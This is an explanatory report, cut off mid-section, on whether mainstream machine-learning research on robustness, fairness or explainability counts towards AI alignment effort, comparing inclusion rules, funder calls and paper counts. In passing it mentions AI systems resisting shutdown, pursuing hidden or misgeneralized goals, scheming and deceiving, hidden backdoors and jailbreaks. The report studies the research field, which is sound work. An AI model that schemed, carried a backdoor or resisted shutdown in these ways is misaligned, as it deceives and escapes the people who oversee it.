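# Whether mainstream machine-learning research counts as work on AI alignment

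## What the question is and the terms it uses

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. Some researchers work on it under that name, or under the broader name of AI safety. Many more work on making machine-learning systems robust, explainable or fair, and most of them never mention alignment. People who have tried to add up the effort going into alignment disagree about whether to include this larger body of research. In this report, "labelled research" means research presented as AI safety or alignment work, and "mainstream research" means all other machine-learning research.

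Liu, Yang and colleagues' *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* is a fairly typical piece of mainstream research from November 2025. They wanted to make image classifiers harder to fool with adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered very slightly so that a network gets them wrong. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates this with a photograph of a panda. A network labels the photograph correctly but mislabels a copy that looks identical to a human eye.

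The usual defence is adversarial training, which means generating altered pictures during training and teaching the network to label them correctly. Formally, the aim is to find the parameters $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_i\ \max_{\|x_i'-x_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ L\big(f_\theta(x_i'),\,y_i\big)$$

where $x_i$ is a training picture, $y_i$ its correct label, $f_\theta$ the network and $L$ the penalty for a wrong answer. The inner maximum stands for an attacker who may change each pixel by at most $\epsilon$ and picks the most damaging change. The outer minimum is the developer, training against that attacker.

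Liu and colleagues noticed that robustness swings up and down early in this process and then declines late in it, as the network overfits. Their main fix is to blend the parameters after each pass through the data with those from the pass before:

$$\theta'_t=\lambda\,\theta'_{t-1}+(1-\lambda)\,\theta_t$$

The weight $\lambda$ on the old parameters rises from about 0.18 after the first pass to about 0.93 after the 120th. The researchers tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes, and let the attacker shift each pixel value by up to 8 steps out of 255. Under AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks, their network classified 48.8% of the test pictures correctly. The best rival method scored 48.4%, and plain adversarial training scored 46.3%.

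None of this concerns AI alignment. The paper does use the word "aligning", but it means bringing the network's raw output scores for an altered picture into line with its scores for the original. Its stated motive is that neural networks already run in safety systems and so need to be reliable. Chinese public science funds paid for the work. Should it count towards the world's effort on alignment?

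### Agendas, neglectedness and why people count

Research labelled as alignment work tends to be organised into alignment agendas, which are research programmes that each aim at a stated alignment problem. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Methodology* (2025) describes how one yearly catalogue sorted the field into about 70 agendas. The compilers grouped papers by similar methods, similar aims, or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators", so the boundaries are loose. In one agenda, covered in Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), researchers use fairly light tools to look inside a model, partly in the hope of detecting hidden goals. Another long-standing agenda is scalable oversight, which *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025) describes as ensuring alignment when people cannot practically evaluate a system's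 outputs directly. Some alignment problems get more attention than others. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) lists 24 agendas that address the difficulty of specifying human values and only six that address the tendency of a goal-directed agent to resist shutdown.

Neglectedness is how little effort a problem receives relative to its importance, though the EA Forum's *Neglectedness* page counts only the resources going to the problem. People in effective altruism, a movement that tries to send money and careers where they will do the most good, use the idea to help choose problems. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit in that movement that gives career advice, explains it with a fruit tree. The first pickers take the low-hanging fruit, and each later picker has to climb higher for less. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* therefore teaches readers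 to ask how many people and resources a problem already has, as well as how big and how solvable it is.

The essay *Against neglectedness*, by a critic of the method, sets out the arithmetic. The value of adding one person to a problem is a product of scale, solvability and neglectedness:

$$\frac{\text{good done}}{\%\text{ of problem solved}}\times\frac{\%\text{ of problem solved}}{\%\text{ more resources}}\times\frac{\%\text{ more resources}}{\text{extra person}}$$

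The last factor depends only on how many people already work on the problem. Adding one person is an increase of 0.1% if there are already 1,000, but only 0.01% if there are 10,000. 80,000 Hours' *Why the problem you work on is the biggest driver* describes the returns to extra work as roughly logarithmic, which implies that the 100th person on a problem adds about a hundred times as much as the 10,000th.

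The totals matter to people choosing a career. *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, a profile written for them, gave two figures under "Neglectedness": around $50 million spent on reducing the worst AI risks in 2020, and around 300 people working directly on them. More recently, 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* put the number of people working on alignment and control at "probably around 1,000". If including mainstream research makes that number ten times larger, the case for becoming the next alignment researcher is ten times weaker, other things equal. Leech (2020), in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, argued that the usual totals are much too low.

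### Five fields of mainstream research

Robustness researchers study systems that generally work well but fail in particular circumstances, which is close to how CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, defines the field. They study when these failures happen and how to prevent them. Adversarial examples are the most studied case, but systems can also fail without an attacker. For example, image classifiers do worse than people on photographs with random noise in them. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) argued that both weaknesses come from the same phenomenon, so progress on one should go with progress on the other.

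Research on uncertainty estimation studies whether a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If only 70% of the labels that a classifier gives with 90% confidence are correct, the classifier is overconfident, and a doctor or driver relying on it will trust it when they shouldn't. A related task is out-of-distribution detection. For example, a network trained only on pictures of animals should flag a chest X-ray as unfamiliar instead of labeling it as an animal.

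Explainability research tries to work out why a system produced a particular output. Many researchers call it interpretability, and CSET treats the two words as near-synonyms. Anyone can look inside a neural network, but they will find millions or billions of numbers with no obvious meaning. One common tool is a heat map that shows which parts of a picture most influenced the label. If the map for "panda" highlights the bamboo, the network has learned the wrong cue.

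Fairness research studies whether a system treats some groups of people worse than others without good reason. Credit scoring is a standard example and appears in *How we define AI safety*, a guide from ETO, a data project at CSET. A researcher might compare, across racial groups, how often the system refuses applicants who would repay a loan, then look for a training method that narrows the gap.

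Formal verification requires proof. Engineers can show in advance that an aircraft's control system has an extremely low chance of failure, but CSET points out that nobody can yet give similar guarantees for modern machine learning. In the opening case, 48.8% is the share of pictures on which one set of attacks failed, and a better attack might lower it. Someone working on verification would try to prove, for a given picture, that no change within the 8-step limit can alter the label.

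### What "does it count?" asks

Put to the paper by Liu and colleagues, the question runs together three others:

- Does the work belong to the field of AI safety or alignment?
- Does it help solve the alignment problem?
- Does it lower the value of one more researcher on that problem?

Whether a project belongs to a field depends on where one draws the field's boundary. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) examines a simple rule that a project is AI safety research if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms caused by AI systems. Liu and colleagues have a decent claim to be doing AI safety research under this rule, since they want networks in safety systems to stop failing, but they have no claim under a rule that requires research to target an alignment problem.

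Whether the work helps is a factual question that a definition can't settle. It could plausibly help because developers often use one network to grade or filter the output of another, and a grader that can be fooled by small changes to its input is a poor check on a system under pressure to get past it. But critics hold that misreading a photograph and competently pursuing a wrong goal are different kinds of failure. Research may also help without counting as AI safety work. Under ETO's definition, a paper on a better general-purpose training algorithm would probably fall outside AI safety, even though ETO grants that it may have some indirect relevance.

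The value of one more researcher depends on what that researcher would work on. Liu and colleagues compared their method with seven earlier ones on CIFAR-10 and beat the best of them by 0.4 percentage points under AutoAttack, which suggests that most of the easy improvements have been made. That matters to someone starting work on adversarial training for image classifiers, but it doesn't reduce the work left for someone who plans to look for hidden goals in language models. *There can be highly neglected solutions to less neglected problems* makes this point more generally. It proposes counting the people and dollars going to a particular solution, whereas 80,000 Hours counts those going to the whole problem.

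Nearby work can even raise the value of a new alignment researcher. The EA Forum's entry on neglectedness cites an argument by Saulius Šimčikas (2020) that a cause can be too neglected, because the first people to arrive have to set everything up. If robustness researchers leave behind attack software and test sets that an alignment researcher can use, their work helps with alignment and makes the next person on it more productive, at least for a while. So a reasonable person could hold that the Liu paper belongs to AI safety, does little for alignment, and leaves the value of most new alignment researchers unchanged. On that view, it would be a mistake to add the hours spent on the paper to a total meant to guide careers.

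### What a label can mean

The split between labelled and mainstream research sounds clean, but people have at least three things in mind when they talk about a label.

The simplest test of whether a paper counts as alignment work is how its authors describe it. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety relies partly on this test. It collects every preprint with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract, along with everything by about 120 known safety researchers. None of those terms appears in the title or abstract of the Liu paper, or in those of a similar paper, *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023). The second paper also trained image classifiers against small malicious changes, but on a larger and harder set of images. Its best small model reached 50.2% accuracy under attack, 5.8 points better than earlier work. Like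 the Liu paper, it does not discuss alignment, and its closest remark is that the work could make models "robust and safer to deploy".

A label can also mean that a safety organisation or funder stands behind the work, and the two papers differ on this. Singh and colleagues thank Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder of AI safety. Open Philanthropy recommended $300,000 over three years for Hein's research at the University of Tübingen on adversarial robustness "as a means to improve AI safety", and filed the grant under potential risks from advanced AI. The paper does not name a specific grant, so the link is likely but not certain. Still, sorting papers by funder would put Singh and colleagues inside AI safety and Liu and colleagues outside it, though their research is very similar. The backing is clearer for *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), which Redwood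 Research, an AI safety nonprofit, funded after the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed the project. Headcounts often rely on this meaning too. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that there are about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical work, but it starts from a spreadsheet of known organisations, in which a robustness group at an ordinary computer science department has no obvious place.

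Finally, an outsider can sort papers by content, regardless of what their authors or funders call them. In *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier on alignment articles and found that it could identify relevant articles outside their original collection. ETO had staff annotate papers using a written definition, then trained a model to reproduce their annotations. Under that definition, there are reasons both to include and to exclude the Liu paper. Research on adversarial inputs ordinarily qualifies, but papers that rely on benchmark gains to make their case are less likely to, and Liu and colleagues mostly report benchmark gains.

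Sorting papers by their content gives a very different field from sorting them by their backing. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to read the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences from 2019 to 2026, except for one 2026 meeting that had not yet taken place. The model marked 2,328 as AI safety. A second pass through the full texts linked only about 600 of these to a safety organisation or funder on the project's list. That figure is a lower bound, but the project estimates that the second pass missed only around a tenth of the affiliations, so roughly seven in ten of the papers that count as AI safety by content would not count by backing.

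## Rules for deciding which research counts

Anyone who sorts papers by content has to define which content qualifies. ETO wrote a definition for its annotators, and other people have proposed rules that give quite different results. Depending on the rule, the criterion is the harm a project aims to reduce, its topic, whether worry about advanced AI prompted it, or whether its results would help.

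### Aim

Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend the rule that safety research is whatever aims to reduce harm from AI. They expect many safety researchers to agree with this rule, but argue that the field often applies a narrower one in practice. In philosophers' terms, the manifest concept of AI safety is the one researchers think they use, and the operative concept is the one that determines how they actually sort cases. If someone defines safety as preventing harm from AI but doesn't treat a paper on privacy as safety research, their manifest and operative concepts differ.

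Their evidence is mostly how researchers and organisations describe the field. Wikipedia's article on AI safety, for example, begins with accidents, misuse and other harms, then adds that the field is particularly concerned with existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or long-term future. They also cite the researcher Richard Ngo's introduction to "AGI safety", meaning the safety of AI that is as generally capable as people. They read the phrase as a narrower view of the whole field, though Ngo may just have wanted a name for one part of it. This is decent evidence that a narrower usage exists, but it doesn't show how many researchers follow it.

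Harding and Kirk-Giannini begin their case for including bias and privacy with shared causes and methods. A language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training data contained both. Researchers who study robustness and interpretability mostly experiment on existing models, and their methods don't depend on how large the eventual harm might be. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also consider two papers that report similar experiments, only one of which explains how its results bear on future systems. If the field were defined only by concern for future catastrophes, only the paper with the explanation would count, although the experiments contribute about the same.

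Proponents of this broad rule say it still excludes much research on AI ethics, such as work on who may legitimately hold power over AI, justice for people AI has already harmed, or new forms of political representation that AI might allow.

But counting the researchers in a field this wide no longer shows which problems have too few people working on them. Suppose that 1,000 people work on keeping advanced AI under control and 20,000 (an invented number) work on bias, privacy and misinformation. The aim rule puts all 21,000 in one field, where one more person adds about 0.005%. Someone who joins the smaller group still adds 0.1% to the work on controlling advanced AI. Harding and Kirk-Giannini offer a partial answer: funders should rank each project by how much harm it would prevent, whatever the kind. That seems right as advice to funders, but it also means that the size of the field, as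 they define it, is the wrong number to put into the neglectedness formula for alignment.

### Topic

A topic rule is easier to apply because it only needs a list. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues divided the field into four problems:

- Robustness is about withstanding attacks and unusual events.
- Monitoring is about detecting misuse, checking predictions and discovering functions that nobody expected a model to have.
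- Alignment is about building models that represent human values, which are hard to specify, and pursue them safely.
- External safety is about using machine learning to reduce risks in how people handle AI systems, such as cyberattacks.

The list makes it easy for mainstream researchers to see whether their work counts. Someone can usually tell from an abstract that a paper is about robustness, without knowing what worries the authors. The list also comes with reasons for including topics such as the calibration of a model's stated confidence, which falls under monitoring. A person supervising a model has to know when to override it, and Hendrycks and colleagues point out that people who can't tell may defer to the model too much and give up control.

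However, the list includes robustness and monitoring as separate categories from alignment. It therefore supports counting a robustness paper as safety research, but does not directly support counting it as alignment research.

The headings are also coarse. Hendrycks and colleagues observed that most research on adversarial robustness assumed an attacker who can make only small changes to an input, and they warned against focusing too heavily on any one simplification. A copyright filter, for instance, has to catch rotated images, and rotation is a large change to the pixels. The 2025 paper by Liu and colleagues studied the small-change attacker. A topic rule would count it in full, even though Hendrycks and colleagues, who wrote the list, already thought this line of work too dominant.

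The robustness heading covers misread photographs, but it also covers "competent errors", such as a digital assistant that can book flights with a credit card but picks the wrong destination. Such errors are close to goal misgeneralization, in which a system's skills carry over to a new setting but it pursues an unintended goal. Many alignment researchers would therefore recognise competent errors as their own subject.

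### Motive

A stricter rule admits only research motivated by advanced AI. In compiling the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* (2020), Riedel and Deibel required that a paper's contents be "directly motivated by, and substantively inform" the challenge of making transformative AI go well. Transformative AI, or TAI, usually means AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. A paper didn't have to mention TAI, because some authors leave it out for the sake of appearances. But the compilers excluded any paper that someone would probably have written even if nobody had worried about TAI. Without this condition, they would have had to include every paper on adversarial examples.

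The rule makes sense because Riedel and Deibel wanted the database to help donors assess safety organisations, and donors want to know what a donation changes. If carmakers will pay for more reliable image classifiers anyway, a charity that produces another one adds little.

The rule proved hard to apply consistently. A commenter who had worked on formal verification noticed that the database included AugMix, a 2019 paper led by Dan Hendrycks, but left out another paper he led that year, which introduced a test of how well image classifiers cope with damaged pictures and had about four times as many citations. The main difference the commenter could see was that AugMix had co-authors at DeepMind, which the compilers had classed as a safety organisation. The database also had a fairly full list of DeepMind's papers on adversarial robustness, but it omitted a verification paper by university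 researchers that some of those papers followed up.

Riedel added the missing papers but expected to remove them at the next review, along with most of the similar ones from DeepMind. That would have made the database consistent. The commenter replied that most of the included papers from DeepMind and from CHAI, a safety research centre at Berkeley, would fail the same test, since somebody would have written something similar within a few years.

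Outsiders often can't tell what prompted a paper. For example, Hendrycks and a co-author explained in a later post that *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* was written for academics, many of whom would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk. Someone who read only the paper would have underestimated how much that risk mattered to at least one of its authors.

When the commenter pressed the point, Riedel said that "motivation" meant whether a topic was unusually likely to lead to later results on TAI safety, not the authors' reasons for studying it. That is a forecast of how useful the research will be, so the database's rule was less about motive than its wording suggests.

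The motive rule gives the wrong total for neglectedness, even for someone who knows every researcher's motives. Suppose a company works out how to stop attackers from fooling its image filters because customers demand it. Alignment researchers who need a robust filter can use the method even if nobody at the company had heard of transformative AI. A donor can use the motive rule to estimate what worry about advanced AI has produced, but the rule leaves out what other people have contributed to the same problems, which is the quantity in dispute.

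### Usefulness

The alternative is to judge the technical content and ignore why anyone produced it. The commenter on the database argued for something like this with a thought experiment about MIRI, a nonprofit that was among the first to work on AI safety. If a few people at MIRI had worked on verifying neural networks and academics had paid little attention, the MIRI papers would probably have qualified for the database. In reality, two early papers from university groups showed promising ways to verify networks, and many other researchers built on them. It would be odd to count the hypothetical MIRI papers but not the university work, which achieved more.

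Riedel accepted much of this but had a practical objection. Neither compiler had the expertise to judge which papers mattered, and the database was a side project. Riedel had read the abstracts of the two verification papers and, as a layman, couldn't tell that they were notable. Overall citation counts wouldn't have settled the question, because what matters is how often safety papers cite the work. Riedel also worried that non-experts might overestimate a paper's connection to TAI safety if the paper discusses that connection.

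Experts would find it hard too, since they would have to predict whether a result will hold for systems that don't exist yet. As Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out, experiments on current models reduce risks from future ones only if the two are similar enough. For example, a way of supervising models that only write text may not work on other kinds of model, and findings about how today's networks work internally may not carry over to a new design. They think it is more plausible in some cases than in others that the models will be similar enough, so a judge would have to look at each paper separately.

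Usefulness also comes in degrees. A paper might help alignment a tenth as much as a paper aimed at it, so it would be wrong either to count it fully or to exclude it. People who accept the usefulness rule and want to total the research that counts therefore need a relevance discount, the fraction by which they reduce the weight of a unit of mainstream research relative to a unit aimed at alignment.

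Despite these problems, usefulness seems to be the right rule for judging neglectedness, because progress reduces the work left for the next researcher, whoever makes it and for whatever reason. The other rules are mostly substitutes that are easier to apply. Human judgement is hard to avoid with any rule. At *The Alignment Journal*, where Riedel is now one of two managing editors, a board of senior editors spends part of its time on borderline cases.

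### Five papers under the four rules

The choice of rule makes a large difference even for a handful of papers. Here is one from each mainstream field:

- **Robustness.** Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) produced the test that the database first left out. It measures how much worse image classifiers do on pictures with noise, blur, snow and similar damage.
- **Uncertainty.** Guo and colleagues (2017) found that modern neural networks tend to be overconfident, and that a simple rescaling of their outputs corrects much of the problem.
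- **Explainability.** Verma and colleagues (2022) reviewed counterfactual explanations, which tell people what would have changed a decision about them. A bank might tell a rejected applicant that an extra £5,000 of income would have secured the loan.
- **Fairness.** Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial systems that classify faces by gender. The error rate reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.
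- **Formal verification.** Wong and Kolter (2018) trained a network to read handwritten digits and proved that its error rate on the test set would stay below 5.8% under any attack within a fixed limit.

| Paper | Aim: reduces harm from AI? | Topic: on the 2021 list? | Motive: prompted by advanced AI? | Usefulness: helps with alignment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and Dietterich | Yes | Yes, under robustness | Borderline, probably not | Perhaps, as a model for tests on unfamiliar inputs |
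| Guo and colleagues | Probably | Yes, under monitoring | No | Perhaps, if supervisors can rely on a model's stated confidence |
| Verma and colleagues | Not necessarily | Probably not | No | Probably little |
| Buolamwini and Gebru | Yes | Only at a stretch | No | Perhaps a little, as an example of an outside audit |
| Wong and Kolter | Probably | Yes, under robustness | Probably not | Perhaps a lot, if the proofs extend to larger systems |

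The entries under usefulness are first guesses that experiments could overturn. The entries under the other rules are firmer, and they already differ. The motive rule probably excludes all five papers, though Riedel called Hendrycks's work "very borderline". The topic rule counts three as safety research but puts none under the alignment heading. The aim rule admits four of the five.

The sharpest disagreement is over the fairness paper. Buolamwini and Gebru documented a harm from AI systems already on sale, so the paper fits the aim rule about as clearly as any paper could. Yet none of the four problems on the 2021 list is about bias. The paper could fit the list if fairness were treated as a human value that is hard to specify, but that reading would also admit a lot of other research.

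The explainability paper does badly under every rule, even the most generous. Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves use this kind of research as an example of what may fall outside AI safety. Its purpose is to help people understand and perhaps challenge a decision, and it can succeed at that without making the system less harmful. Mechanistic interpretability, another kind of explainability research, would do much better. It tries to work out the steps a network carries out internally, and is meant to help people predict and steer a model's behaviour. Papers within a field can differ this much, so a single verdict can't cover the whole field.

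### What funders ask for

Funders need some rule because they have too little money to accept most applicants. In July 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) opened the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund backed by governments, companies and philanthropists. According to UK AISI's *Our priority research areas*, a project should try either to prevent AI systems from carrying out actions that put collective security at risk, even if the systems attempt them, or to design systems that don't attempt such actions.

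Neither challenge is tied to a field, and applicants don't need to have worried about AI before. In *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, UK AISI says it expects to need researchers who "may have never considered this topic before". The institute sorted its research questions by discipline so that newcomers could go straight to their own, and said it had deliberately concentrated on areas that the safety community underrates.

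But this usefulness rule does require applicants to show how their work relates to AI safety. Under UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), projects on vision models are eligible if applicants can show relevance and potential impact for AI safety. Projects on data privacy and on software and hardware security are in scope if applicants link them to AI safety and security risks. Under the application guidance, proposals should also offer more than incremental improvements to existing work, so one like the Liu paper would probably struggle.

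One project from the first round shows how close to mainstream research a successful proposal can be. According to UK AISI, the team will test a training method called ECD at a larger scale and check whether changing part of the network speeds up training and improves performance. A mainstream machine-learning paper could have the same aims, but the team will also examine whether the method makes training predictable enough to steer towards aligned solutions. The fund is now closed to applications. UK AISI says on its *The Alignment Project* page that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

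Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation that also backs the Alignment Project, is more explicit about what it won't fund. In *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026), it invites work on several subjects that mainstream researchers would recognise, such as how systems behave when conditions differ from those in training, how to estimate the chance of rare failures that may never turn up in a test, and what a weaker overseer can verify about a stronger model. It excludes "fairness, accountability, and bias research not tied to the questions in the agenda", as well as searches for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions) unless they are connected to the basic science of robustness. It also excludes projects that are only about interpretability, but sends those to a separate programme.

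Robustness, uncertainty and verification researchers can find questions close to their own, explainability researchers should mostly apply elsewhere, and fairness researchers need to show a connection to alignment first. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would probably object to that last condition, but it is reasonable for someone measuring effort on alignment, because a fairness project can reduce a serious harm without making progress on alignment.

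Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, used a topic list for its 2025 call, which planned to spend roughly $40 million over five months across 21 research areas. One of the five broad categories was adversarial machine learning, but the areas inside it were much more specific than that name suggests. They included trying to hide backdoors in models and evaluating whether safeguards hold when a model works against them. "Alternatives to adversarial training" was on the list, with the star that Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025) used for its favourite topics. Adversarial training itself, which both the Liu paper and the one by Singh and colleagues tried to improve, was not on the list. Open Philanthropy had picked its topics with a particular problem in mind, the risk that advanced AI could be misaligned, which its *Request for Proposals* (2025) stressed.

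The rule for UK AISI's smaller Challenge Fund is the closest to the test in Riedel and Deibel's database. In its 2025 call, UK AISI asked for research that would not happen without its money. This keeps the useful part of the motive rule, which is asking what a grant changes, without requiring guesses about why people chose their subject.

These funding calls also affect later counts of alignment researchers. If a computer-vision researcher wins a grant by explaining how an existing line of work bears on misaligned AI, they will be counted as a new alignment researcher in any tally based on funding or on how papers describe themselves, though their methods may have barely changed. Some of the apparent growth in alignment research could therefore be mainstream research under a new description, and someone who already counted that research as useful should not count it again.

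## How the totals change with the definition

Several groups have tried to count AI safety papers, and their totals run from 383 to about 56,000. Part of that gap comes from where they looked, and much of the rest from whether they counted work on robustness, explainability and the other mainstream fields.

### Counts that let mainstream research in

The largest totals come from ETO, whose *Still a drop in the bucket* estimated that researchers published about 45,000 AI safety articles between 2018 and 2023, around 2% of all AI research. The estimate covers every AI article with an English title and abstract in a database of hundreds of millions of scholarly articles. ETO counts research as AI safety if it focuses on getting AI systems to do their intended job in real conditions with few bad side effects, which ordinarily includes work on robustness, explainability, bias and verification.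 An earlier edition, *The state of global AI safety research*, highlighted clusters of papers on data poisoning, algorithmic fairness, explainable machine learning, gender bias and out-of-distribution detection, none of which is specific to alignment.

The rule also leaves out some research labelled as alignment. ETO excludes research agendas, and a paper is less likely to qualify if it mainly reframes a problem or poses questions for later work, as a fair amount of early writing on alignment did.

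ETO trained its classifier on rough labels, which came from simple rules based on keywords and other clues such as publication year. The team kept the rules that were right at least 74% of the time. ETO warns that the classifier produces some false positives and that its totals are estimates. The newest figures cover 2019 to 2024. ETO's *AI safety* page lists 11,829 articles with an American author, or 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 articles altogether.

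Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, also found a broad field, but in a set of only 383 papers. In November 2023 they searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research for papers that mention AI or machine learning together with a word starting with "safe", "robust" or "align". They found 2,666, and another 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers. To get to 383, they dropped papers that weren't mainly about AI, didn't state a need for safe AI, or applied only to one narrow use.

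Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the remaining papers into eight kinds of risk. The largest group was about noise and outliers, for example classifiers that perform badly because some of their training labels are wrong. The smallest was about undesirable behaviour, including whether an agent would let people correct it. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is much wider than existential risk, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue the same on philosophical grounds.

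That result is partly due to the search terms. "Robust" is a common word in statistics, so searching for it returns many papers about noisy data. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh didn't search for "interpretability", "oversight" or "reward hacking". They also left out the online forums where some alignment researchers publish, and included preprints only if they came up through citations. Their screening removed about 86% of the papers, which must have included many irrelevant ones, but it couldn't add kinds of paper the search had missed. The review is decent evidence that plenty of peer-reviewed robustness research is presented as a way to make AI safe, but weak evidence about how much of the field each kind of research makes up.

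Two other broad counts use different corpora. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) classed 1,178 of 9,439 generative AI papers, or 12.5%, as "safety and reliability" research. The papers came from five companies and six American universities and were published between January 2020 and March 2025. Their definition covers technical and policy work both before and after a system's release, and a paper can qualify just by making models more reliable. They contrast this with an earlier count by Delaney and colleagues, which included only technical research on systems before release. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* counted 992 papers on "responsible AI" at leading conferences in 2023 and 1,278 in 2024.

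### Counts that keep most of it out

In November 2026, Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, published a count with a much narrower rule. They gave a language model the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers accepted between 2020 and 2025 at ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. The model put each paper into one of four classes:

- **Safety** is research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe.
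- **Ethics** is research on harms to people and groups, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.
- **Reliability and explainability** covers robustness, uncertainty and explanation for narrow or already deployed models.
- **General machine learning** is everything else.

Silva and Oduro argue that the field ignores harm to Black people. They don't endorse the narrow definition of safety, but they chose it because AI companies use it to decide which risks require action.

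The totals depend heavily on the rules for borderline cases. Research on fooling a language model counts as safety, but research on fooling an image classifier counts as reliability, so the 2025 paper by Liu and colleagues would not count as safety. Interpretability work counts as safety if it gives a general insight into how models reason, even if it studies a toy model, while explanations meant for people affected by a decision count as ethics.

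The first pass kept 3,172 papers as possible safety research. In a second pass, the model confirmed 2,182 in which safety was at least as important as any other goal. By this measure, safety grew from 34 papers in 2020 (0.5% of the total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Some of this growth may come from the rules for borderline cases. If a researcher attacked image classifiers in 2020 and language models in 2025, the classification of their work would have shifted from reliability to safety, even if their methods and motives hadn't changed much.

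*How much of ML research is about AI safety*, the July 2026 tracker of three machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS), gives a very similar picture. It puts safety at 0.3% of accepted papers in 2019, or nine papers, and 8.3% in 2026, or 999. For the years in which both sources give a figure, the shares are almost the same:

| Year | Silva and Oduro | 2026 tracker |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.5% | 0.7% |
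| 2023 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 4.0% | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 6.4% | 6.1% |

The agreement between the two projects is less reassuring than it looks, because their methods were similar and they covered mostly the same papers. Both used a DeepSeek model to sort papers by title and abstract into four classes with nearly identical names. The tracker's three conferences supply 40,885 of Silva and Oduro's 69,290 papers, and the tracker lists 41,114 accepted papers for the same six years. Given these similarities, a large difference between their results would have been worrying.

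Silva and Oduro ran a somewhat better check by using a model from a different developer to repeat the first pass on a sample of papers. The two models agreed on whether to keep a paper as safety or ethics in 98% of cases, weighted to the whole corpus. But both models had the same instructions, so the check shows that models can apply the definition consistently, not that the definition is good.

Even the narrow totals are too broad for some purposes. A total of 2,182, for example, is little help to someone who wants to know how crowded research on scheming is. Silva and Oduro found 14 papers mainly about scheming and deception, and two mainly about control, which means preventing an AI system from causing harm even if it is trying to. The tracker's figures were higher, at 34 and nine, partly because it includes 2026. Interpretability alone had several hundred papers in both projects. Both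 looked only at main conference proceedings, so they missed the workshop papers, preprints and blog posts where a lot of safety research appears.

### Why the percentages can't be compared

The broadest definition gives one of the lowest percentages. ETO's rule puts safety at 2% of AI research, while the narrow rules put it at 6% or more in recent years. This is mainly because the percentages have different denominators.

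ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine between 2019 and 2024, roughly 10% of English-language AI research. This implies a total of about two million articles, of which ETO's 56,000 safety articles are about 2.8%. If ETO excluded medicine, and if none of the medical articles counted as safety, the share would rise to about 3.1%. Silva and Oduro instead divide by the number of papers at ten selective conferences, which are a small and unrepresentative part of AI research.

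Strauss and colleagues use yet another denominator. Apart from research posted by Anthropic and OpenAI, their 9,439 papers include only those with a term such as "language model", "GPT" or "transformer" in the title or abstract. This excludes most papers on image classifiers from both the safety count and the total, so their 12.5% is weak evidence about machine learning as a whole.

The totals also depend on the years counted. In Silva and Oduro's data, 85% of the safety papers appeared in 2024 or 2025, after the period covered by ETO's 2% figure. Only 320 of their 34,617 papers from 2020 to 2023 (0.9%) were safety papers.

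| Count | Papers searched | Are robustness and explainability in? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | All AI articles in English, 2018–2023 | Yes | About 45,000 (2%) |
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | 2,783 search results, up to November 2023 | Yes | 383 |
| Strauss and colleagues | 9,439 generative AI papers from 11 institutions, 2020–2025 | Yes | 1,178 (12.5%) |
| Silva and Oduro | 69,290 papers from ten conferences, 2020–2025 | Only partly | 2,182 (3.1%) |
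| 2026 tracker | 55,794 papers from three conferences, 2019–2026 | Only partly | 2,328 (4.2%) |

Growth rates are just as sensitive to the definition. Stanford HAI's count of responsible AI papers rose by 29% between 2023 and 2024, while the number of safety papers in the tracker more than tripled, from 101 to 370. The two counts may cover different conferences, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Concern about advanced AI probably grew much faster in this period than research on responsible AI in general. Projecting the number of alignment papers from the slower rate would give a badly wrong answer.

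### The same papers under two definitions

Applying two definitions to the same set of papers gives a cleaner comparison. Silva and Oduro could do this because Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, had already classified papers from many of the same conferences.

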